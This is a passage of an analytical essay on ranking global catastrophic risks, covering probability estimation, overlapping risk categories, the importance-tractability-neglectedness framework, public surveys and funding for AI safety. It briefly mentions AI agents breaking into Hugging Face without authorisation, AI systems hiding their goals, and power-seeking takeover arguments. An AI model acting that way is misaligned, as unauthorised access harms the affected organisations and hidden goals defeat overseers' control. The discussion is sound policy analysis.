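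As a rule of thumb, if an event has not happened in n years, statisticians can be about 95% confident that its yearly chance is below 3 ÷ n. Nuclear-armed states have gone nearly 80 years without a nuclear war, which puts the yearly chance below about 4%. But a yearly risk of nearly 4% would mean a 98% chance over a century. So the long peace rules out very little, and RAND's range from negligible to more than 80% is more reasonable than it sounds.

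The rule doesn't work for AI because it assumes that the danger stays the same from year to year. Ten safe years with weak systems are little evidence that a year with much stronger ones will be safe. Analysts therefore have to use other evidence, such as tests of what systems can do, incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face, and arguments about what would have to go wrong for a catastrophe to happen. This evidence can raise or lower an estimate, but it can't produce a frequency. Engineered pandemics pose much the same problem.

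Experts' judgements can stand in for a missing record, but a single figure hides how unsure the experts are. Leaving out that uncertainty can distort the expected loss, which depends on the average of the possible probabilities rather than the middle one. Suppose an expert thinks hazard B's yearly chance could equally well be 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1%. The middle estimate is still 0.01%, but the average is 0.037%, so the expected loss rises nearly fourfold, from 400,000 deaths a year to almost 1.5 million.

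That result is arithmetically correct, and it is a reason to take uncertain risks seriously. But it also means that the least plausible high estimate can determine the ranking. A sceptic can fairly ask why anyone should believe the 0.1% figure. If analysts report the whole range, readers can see that the dispute is about that one number.

### Which heading the deaths go under

Even if we knew every probability exactly, we would still have to decide how to count risks that overlap. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe this century is 3% from pandemics and 2% from AI, and one of the three percentage points for pandemics comes from attacks in which people use AI to design the disease. An analyst could count that point under pandemics, under AI, or under both.

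| Where the AI-assisted point goes | Pandemics | AI | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under pandemics | 3% | 2% | 5% |
| Under AI | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| Under both | 3% | 3% | 6% |

Moving the point reverses the ranking, even though the danger is unchanged. Counting the same event under both categories produces a tie and a total that is too high.

A better question is how far the total risk would fall if such AI did not exist. Suppose the attackers' chance of success would have been 0.4 points without it. AI then adds only 0.6 points to the pandemic risk, and its contribution is 2.6. But AI may also help scientists develop vaccines. If that has removed 0.8 points of risk from other pandemics, AI's net contribution falls to 1.8. The same facts can support any figure from 1.8 to 3 for AI, depending on what the analyst wants to know.

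Institutions classify AI differently. The International Science Council's *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (2023) reviewed 302 hazards and identified ten that could escalate into a global catastrophe. It left out AI and climate change because the council treated them as processes that create or amplify other hazards. RAND made AI one of its six hazards, counted its effects on some of the others as part of the danger, and put "unaligned artificial general intelligence" (very capable AI with the wrong goals) on its chart as a separate item. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks report 2026* uses a much narrower label, the military use of AI, and warns against addressing it separately from weapons of mass destruction or climate change.

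Researchers who start from AI tend to define its risks broadly. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) covers six, and only two of them are forms of losing control of AI. The others are attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyber attacks, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict. An analyst of war or pandemics could count most of these as part of their own subject. The Center for New American Security's *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024) warns that confusion over how to define and separate severe AI hazards could make it harder for policymakers to see what is unique about the threats from AI.

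The parts of AI risk also can't simply be added up, because they overlap. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts usually give estimates, see the group's answers and then revise their own. The study's 272 experts judged each of 24 AI risks more than 5% likely to cause catastrophic outcomes. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be above 70%. If they were all descriptions of the same event, it could be little more than 5%. The list includes AI-enabled weapons, dangerous capabilities and competition between developers, and the business school MIT Sloan gives designing bioweapons as an example of AI misuse. One attack with an AI-designed disease could fall under all three headings, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is probably well below the figure for independent risks.

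Survey respondents also seem to connect these dangers. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues asked 400 registered US voters and 120 AI experts to judge the likelihood and impact of 18 scenarios. These included terrorist attacks with AI weapons, a war between great powers, the collapse of civilisation, lost privacy and economic instability.

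Voters rated the risks as both more likely and more harmful than the experts did, and the gap was wider for harm. Both groups thought the existential scenarios were much less likely than the economic and ethical ones, but much worse if they happened. On a risk matrix, the existential scenarios would therefore fall in the corner for low likelihood and high harm, where Cox's criticism applies most strongly.

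Voters who thought AI misuse was likely also tended to think AI-driven conflict was likely, and those who expected conflict tended to expect catastrophe. The experts' estimates of these likelihoods were less closely related. But experts who expected great harm from a war between great powers also tended to expect great harm from civilisational collapse.

The voters may think that misuse could lead to war and war to collapse, but their answers could equally come from a general pessimism that raises every estimate. The expert sample was also small. The researchers emailed 8,000 people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences, and only 120 agreed to take part.

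Every scenario in the survey was about AI, so a war between great powers counted as an AI risk. A respondent who feared that war could have given the same answer to a survey about nuclear weapons. To separate the risk AI adds from the general risk of war, a pollster could ask how likely a great-power war is, and then how likely it would be if nobody developed AI any further.

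## Does the larger risk deserve the higher priority?

Even if analysts agreed on the size of every risk and counted no death twice, they couldn't tell from that alone which risk should get the next million dollars, because the money may reduce a small risk much more than a large one.

Two hypothetical disasters would each kill a billion people. The first has a 1% chance of happening this century and the second a 3% chance, so their expected death tolls are 10 million and 30 million. A charity with $10 million could cut the first risk by 0.01 percentage points, preventing 100,000 expected deaths, or the second by 0.001 points, preventing 10,000. The money prevents ten times as many expected deaths when spent on the smaller risk.

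### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Some grant-makers and charities compare problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness. The non-profit 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, explains its version in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* and credits the grant-maker Coefficient Giving with creating the original. Importance is how much good it would do to solve the whole problem. Tractability is the share of the problem that extra effort would solve. Neglectedness is how little effort already goes into the problem, compared with its size. The calculation uses the current budget to measure it:

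Good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The middle quantities cancel, so the product is the good that one more dollar does. For example, the world might already spend $100 million a year on the first of the two invented disasters and $3 billion on the second.

| | 1% risk | 3% risk |
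|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 10 million | 30 million |
| Current spending a year | $100 million | $3 billion |
| Increase from an extra $10 million | 10% | 0.33% |
| Share of the risk that the extra money removes | 1% | 0.033% |
| Expected deaths prevented | 100,000 | 10,000 |

A 1% increase in spending removes 0.1% of either risk, so the two are equally tractable. The larger risk is three times as important, but the smaller one is 30 times as neglected.

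That advantage shrinks as spending on the smaller risk grows. 80,000 Hours thinks that each doubling of resources usually solves about the same share of a problem, because people take the best opportunities first. If so, the next dollar does equal good on either risk once spending on the smaller one reaches about $1 billion.

Neglectedness is the easiest of the three factors to estimate, so people are tempted to rely on it too much. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) warns researchers against dismissing a problem just because others are working on it, since priority depends on the product of the factors. *Against neglectedness*, an essay on an online forum, argues that 80,000 Hours gives the factor too much weight. A problem can also be neglected for a good reason. For example, few people try to prevent the causes of ageing, partly because many scientists think it would be very hard.

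The framework also favours narrow problems. Malaria looks more pressing than global health as a whole because it is an especially promising part of it. Someone who compares "loss of control of AI" with "climate change" may therefore favour AI without meaning to.

Tractability is the hardest factor to estimate, and estimates for AI are mostly guesswork. If nobody knows whether $10 million would cut a risk by 0.01 or 0.001 percentage points, that uncertainty matters more than whether the risk is 1% or 3%.

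### What the public means by priority

Most people don't calculate how much good the next dollar would do. In *Priorities for Preventive Action*, the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman tested whether Americans want the government to spend most on the risks they think do the most harm. He surveyed 3,000 adults about 100 dangers to life, from cancer and falls to nuclear war and extraterrestrials. Each person compared 60 random pairs of risks, choosing, for example, which had killed more Americans in the previous year, which was more unfair to its victims, or which the federal government had more responsibility to reduce. A risk's score on each question was the share of its comparisons in which people chose it.

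People ranked the dangers fairly accurately. The correlation between their mortality scores and the actual numbers of deaths was 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect match. But Friedman found that their views about harm only weakly predicted what they wanted the government to spend money on. Other things being equal, a risk's priority score was about one point higher for every ten points it gained in harm, four points higher for every ten in unfairness, and more than three points higher for every ten in government responsibility.

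Terrorism is an example of this pattern. People ranked it 58th for harm but second for both unfairness and government responsibility, and it came third for priority. The supplement to *Priorities for Preventive Action* lists the rankings of the threats discussed here.

| Place out of 100 | AI | Nuclear war | Pandemics | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total government spending | 88 | 21 | 37 | 38 |
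| An extra $1 billion | 86 | 27 | 35 | 53 |
| Harm to Americans last year | 95 | 96 | 88 | 79 |
| Unfairness to victims | 93 | 11 | 15 | 78 |
| Government responsibility | 69 | 1 | 19 | 28 |
| Potential harm in a disastrous year | 97 | 5 | 22 | 61 |

AI and nuclear war ranked next to each other for harm but 67 places apart for priority. Fairness and responsibility may explain the gap, but so may the harm people expected in a very bad year, for which nuclear war ranked fifth and AI 97th. Last year's deaths are a poor measure of the danger from a catastrophe that has not happened yet, so Friedman's conclusion that values matter more than perceived harm is more convincing for car accidents and terrorism than for catastrophes.

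The results are also correlations, and people may call a danger unfair because they already want the government to deal with it. Friedman wrote during Donald Trump's first term, years before ChatGPT, so AI would probably rank higher now.

People ranked problems in nearly the same order for total spending as for an extra $1 billion, with a correlation of 0.95. Cancer came first on both lists, although it already gets a great deal of money. So the public's priorities mostly reflect which problems people think matter and whose job it is to address them, and very little where the next dollar would achieve most.

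British opinion shows a similar gap between likelihood and priority. In its January 2022 poll on the likely causes of human extinction, YouGov also asked which ones the government should make contingency plans for. The bees dying out was chosen as a likely cause by 16%, but 72% wanted a plan for it. For a pandemic the figures were 30% and 84%, and for nuclear war 43% and 79%. This makes sense because losing the bees would damage harvests even if humanity survived, and respondents could support more than one plan.

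Support for a plan on AI rose from 27% in 2016 to 43%, the largest gain of any danger on the list, but remained well below the 57% for asteroid strikes. Even when people could support every plan without giving up another, most did not ask for one on AI.

### The argument for putting AI first

80,000 Hours has ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016. In June 2025, it merged its categories into a single ranking and added more AI problems, according to its *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* (2025). Loss of control now comes first, followed by the use of AI to seize power, and then pandemics. Great-power war, factory farming, global health and climate change rank lower.

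The argument in 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* rests, like Parfit's, on the lives that extinction would prevent. If there is one generation a century and the Earth stays habitable for another 100 million years, a million generations could follow ours. They can't vote or buy anything, so governments and markets neglect them. Toby Ord, who estimated in *The Precipice* that AI poses by far the highest risk of an existential catastrophe, reasons similarly.

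80,000 Hours ranks climate change lower because it thinks climate change is very unlikely to end civilisation and because much more money already goes into it. Its article *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought* gives neglectedness as one reason 80,000 Hours' list differs from YouGov's April 2023 poll, in which more Americans were concerned about nuclear weapons and world war than about AI.

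How much future people should count depends on a theory of value. If a world's value is the sum of everyone's welfare, a million more generations matter enormously. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) finds that preventing extinction can also matter greatly if value is average welfare, even though extra people of ordinary welfare would seem to add little. This holds when the future population is very large and so is the number of people whose lives our choices can't affect, such as everyone who has already died.

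The case for prioritizing AI doesn't have to rest on the far future. *Probing the Improbable* (2008), which Ord co-wrote, points out that a disaster that destroyed the Earth would be at least as bad as the deaths of everyone alive, whatever we think about future generations. With about eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction is therefore at least as bad as 80 million certain deaths.

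Spending on AI safety can be roughly compared with ordinary charity. According to 80,000 Hours, some health charities can save a child's life for $3,000. If they could absorb $1 billion at that price, they would save about 333,000 children. To save as many lives in expectation, $1 billion spent on AI safety would have to cut the chance of extinction by about 0.004 percentage points. That is about one part in 2,400 of Ord's 10% estimate, or one part in 90 of the superforecasters' 0.38%.

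So even someone who accepts the superforecasters' low estimate could put AI ahead of malaria if $1 billion would remove more than about 1% of the risk, though nobody has shown that it would. The calculation suggests that the dispute is at least as much about tractability as about the size of the risk. 80,000 Hours says that AI and pandemics would plausibly remain its top problems if it ignored future generations and animals, provided that highly capable AI arrived as soon as 2030.

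80,000 Hours also acknowledges that its ranking is probably wrong in some ways. It has concentrated on AI since April 2025 and no longer actively investigates unrelated problems, so the ranking is better evidence of why people put AI first than of how climate change compares today.

### Doubts about the value of the future

David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that people who think extinction is likely should value preventing it less. If every century is dangerous, surviving this one gains humanity only a short future.

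A simple model shows why. Suppose the chance of extinction is the same in every century, r. The average number of centuries humanity survives is then:

Expected centuries = (1 − r) ÷ r

If the risk is 20% in every century, humanity can expect to survive four more centuries, and removing all the risk from this century alone would raise that to five. If the risk is 1%, doing the same would raise the figure from 99 to 100. In both cases, making this century completely safe adds one expected century rather than a million generations. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point therefore adds a whole century when the risk is 1%, but only a twentieth of a century when it is 20%.

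The natural reply is that the risk will change. Ord thinks humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period, after which the risk could fall to a very low level. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in each later one, humanity can expect about 10,000 more centuries if it survives this one, so cutting this century's risk by one percentage point adds about 100 centuries to its expected future. Even if there is only a one-in-ten chance that this is right, the cut is worth about ten centuries. A sceptic can object that the whole calculation then depends on an optimistic guess.

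Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall in this way. *Extinction risk and longtermism* replies that it would be overconfident to give humanity a very low chance of surviving a billion years. *Space settlement and the time of perils* adds that if people settled many worlds, only a few settlements would have to last. It also notes that Thorstad's paper leaves out the effects of AI, which is a serious gap here because very capable AI might make later centuries safe or make them worse.

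But Thorstad's model cuts the value of preventing extinction from any cause, so it doesn't lower AI's priority compared with engineered pandemics. It does lower AI's priority compared with problems whose harm falls mainly on people alive now or soon, such as malaria or floods.

### Doubts about the danger

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, also disputes one of the main arguments that AI could end humanity. The argument is that power is useful for almost any goal, so a capable system with the wrong goals would try to get it, and might take it from us permanently. Thorstad accepts that power is useful but denies that the rest follows. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Anyone arguing that AI will disempower humanity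 has to show that it will care little enough about the consequences to accept them.

Thorstad thinks present examples of AI systems with the wrong goals don't establish this. In one, a simple system that had learned to open chests with keys began collecting keys and ignoring the chests. Language models have a much better grasp of what people want. When Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave moral reasons.

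A chatbot's answers about an imaginary case are weak evidence of what an agent will do when it has a task to finish. A system could understand human values without acting on them, and one that wanted to disempower people would have a reason to hide it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without authorisation, but a break-in is very far from taking control of the world, so the incident doesn't refute Thorstad. His argument shows that some well-known reasons for a high estimate are weaker than they look. It doesn't give a low estimate, and it doesn't apply to the danger that people will use AI to build weapons or seize power.

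In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades because businesses and institutions take a long time to adopt new tools. If AI spreads as slowly, society would have time to notice harms and respond, as it has with other technologies. They favour making society more resilient and worry that drastic controls designed for a future superintelligence would concentrate power in a few companies and governments.

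This is probably the strongest practical argument against putting AI takeover first, because the measures Narayanan and Kapoor recommend would be useful even if their view of the speed of change is wrong. Its weak point is the assumption that people can learn from mistakes, which would fail if the first serious loss of control were irreversible. Forecasters have underestimated how fast AI improves on tests, but that doesn't show that Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong, because their claim is about how fast the world puts AI to use.

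### Climate, war and the harm AI does now

People who put climate change first can point out that it is already killing people and that its causes are well understood. Engineers also know how to cut emissions, so the tractability of climate change is much less uncertain than that of AI risk.

80,000 Hours replies that the damage would come in a richer world. If the economy grows by 2.5% a year, people will be about six times richer in 75 years, or 4.2 times richer after a 30% loss from climate change. These figures are averages, though, and in the same article 80,000 Hours expects the poorest people to suffer most, with maize yields near the equator falling by about 24% under 5°C of warming. Someone who gives extra weight to the poorest can rank climate change higher without disputing any of the forecasts.

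The case for ranking war first is that the weapons exist and a few people could launch them within minutes. A war between great powers could kill billions, and their rivalry makes other dangers worse, including a race to build powerful AI. Those who put AI first answer that a nuclear war would probably leave survivors, which matters much more to someone who counts future generations than to someone who counts only the living. They could add that governments already work to prevent war, but defence budgets are a poor measure of that work, since some weapons make war more likely.

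Others think the harm AI does now should come first. The victims of a biased hiring system or an AI-assisted fraud exist, researchers can count them, and governments can see whether a remedy works. Friedman's results suggest that the unfairness of such harms would also matter to voters. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) describes a further argument, that AI could end humanity only by exploiting human weaknesses such as poor institutions. Because we have good reasons to repair those weaknesses anyway, the argument goes, scenarios of an AI takeover need few resources of their own.

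The last step of the argument is the doubtful one. Better institutions would help against many dangers, but engineers would still need specialised research to find out whether a particular system is hiding its goals. Concern about biased hiring is unlikely to lead anyone to fund that research.

### How much money each problem gets

How neglected a risk is depends on current budgets, and those for AI are changing quickly. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists the main philanthropic funders, and its figures add up to roughly $550 million for 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion for 2026. Coefficient Giving accounts for $400 million of this in 2025 and $1 billion in 2026. The figures are best guesses and count some grants twice.

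| Problem | Philanthropic funding a year | All funding a year |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | About $550 million in 2025, about $1.8 billion expected in 2026 | No reliable total |
| Pandemics | About $1 billion | Probably under $10 billion for preventing the worst pandemics |
| Climate change | $6–10 billion in 2024 | About $1.6 trillion |

The figures for pandemics and climate change come from 80,000 Hours. The rows don't cover quite the same kinds of spending. Presumably, much of the climate total pays for solar panels and electric vehicles, some of which people would buy anyway, and the AI row leaves out what companies and governments spend on safety.

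Even so, AI is no longer obviously more neglected than pandemics. If the estimates are right, philanthropists will give more to AI safety in 2026 than to preventing pandemics. If each doubling of funding solves the same share of a problem, the next dollar does about a third as much good once funding has tripled. Someone who put AI slightly ahead of pandemics in 2024 may need to reverse the order now, unless faster progress in AI has created better opportunities to reduce the risk.

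AI safety still looks small beside the AI industry. US private investment in AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). That is more than $500 for every philanthropic dollar spent on safety that year. 80,000 Hours estimates that about 1,000 people work on keeping AI aligned and under control.

These figures apply to the next dollar or career, not to the ideal division of all resources. 80,000 Hours says its list would have to be totally different if everyone followed it, because the top problems would soon be crowded. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* makes the same point about whole research communities and large grant-makers, whose decisions change how neglected a problem is. So "AI first" can be bad advice for a government even when it is good advice for one graduate.

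### Where the risks share remedies and where they compete

Some measures reduce several risks at once. Health agencies could test waste water for unfamiliar genetic material, stockpile protective equipment and install ultraviolet lights that disinfect the air in buildings. These would help against a natural pandemic, a laboratory leak or a disease designed with AI. An analyst might count them as pandemic spending, but someone who worries mainly about AI could sensibly fund them too.

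Computer security is similar, since it protects power stations and hospitals from criminals, hostile states and AI agents that escape control. Better relations between great powers would lower the risk of war and could also make it easier to agree on limits for AI. Climate change has less in common with the other risks, since cutting emissions does little to prevent people from losing control of an AI system.

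Measures that reduce one risk can also raise another. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) warns that slowing AI down could do net harm if the danger from other technologies builds up in the meantime. Suppose, for illustration, that a ten-year delay would cut the risk from AI from 5% to 4%. If advanced AI would have removed 0.2 percentage points of other risk a year, for example by producing vaccines faster, the delay adds two points of other risk to remove one point of AI risk. If AI would have removed only 0.05 points a year, the delay adds half a point and is worthwhile. Research on making AI safe avoids this problem unless it also speeds up the technology.

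Causes compete most directly for philanthropic money, since a grant for AI safety can't also pay for malaria nets, and for researchers who could work on either problem. They compete less in public budgets. A government could require AI companies to pay for independent safety tests without taking money from flood defences or vaccines.

Passing the law would still take up time in a legislature that also has to deal with wars, energy prices and hospitals. Attention to climate change fell when Covid-19 arrived, though worry about it did not, and an AI bill could stall in the same way during the next crisis. Governments can reduce this problem by setting up a permanent body with its own staff and budget, whose officials can keep testing AI systems after ministers turn to something else.
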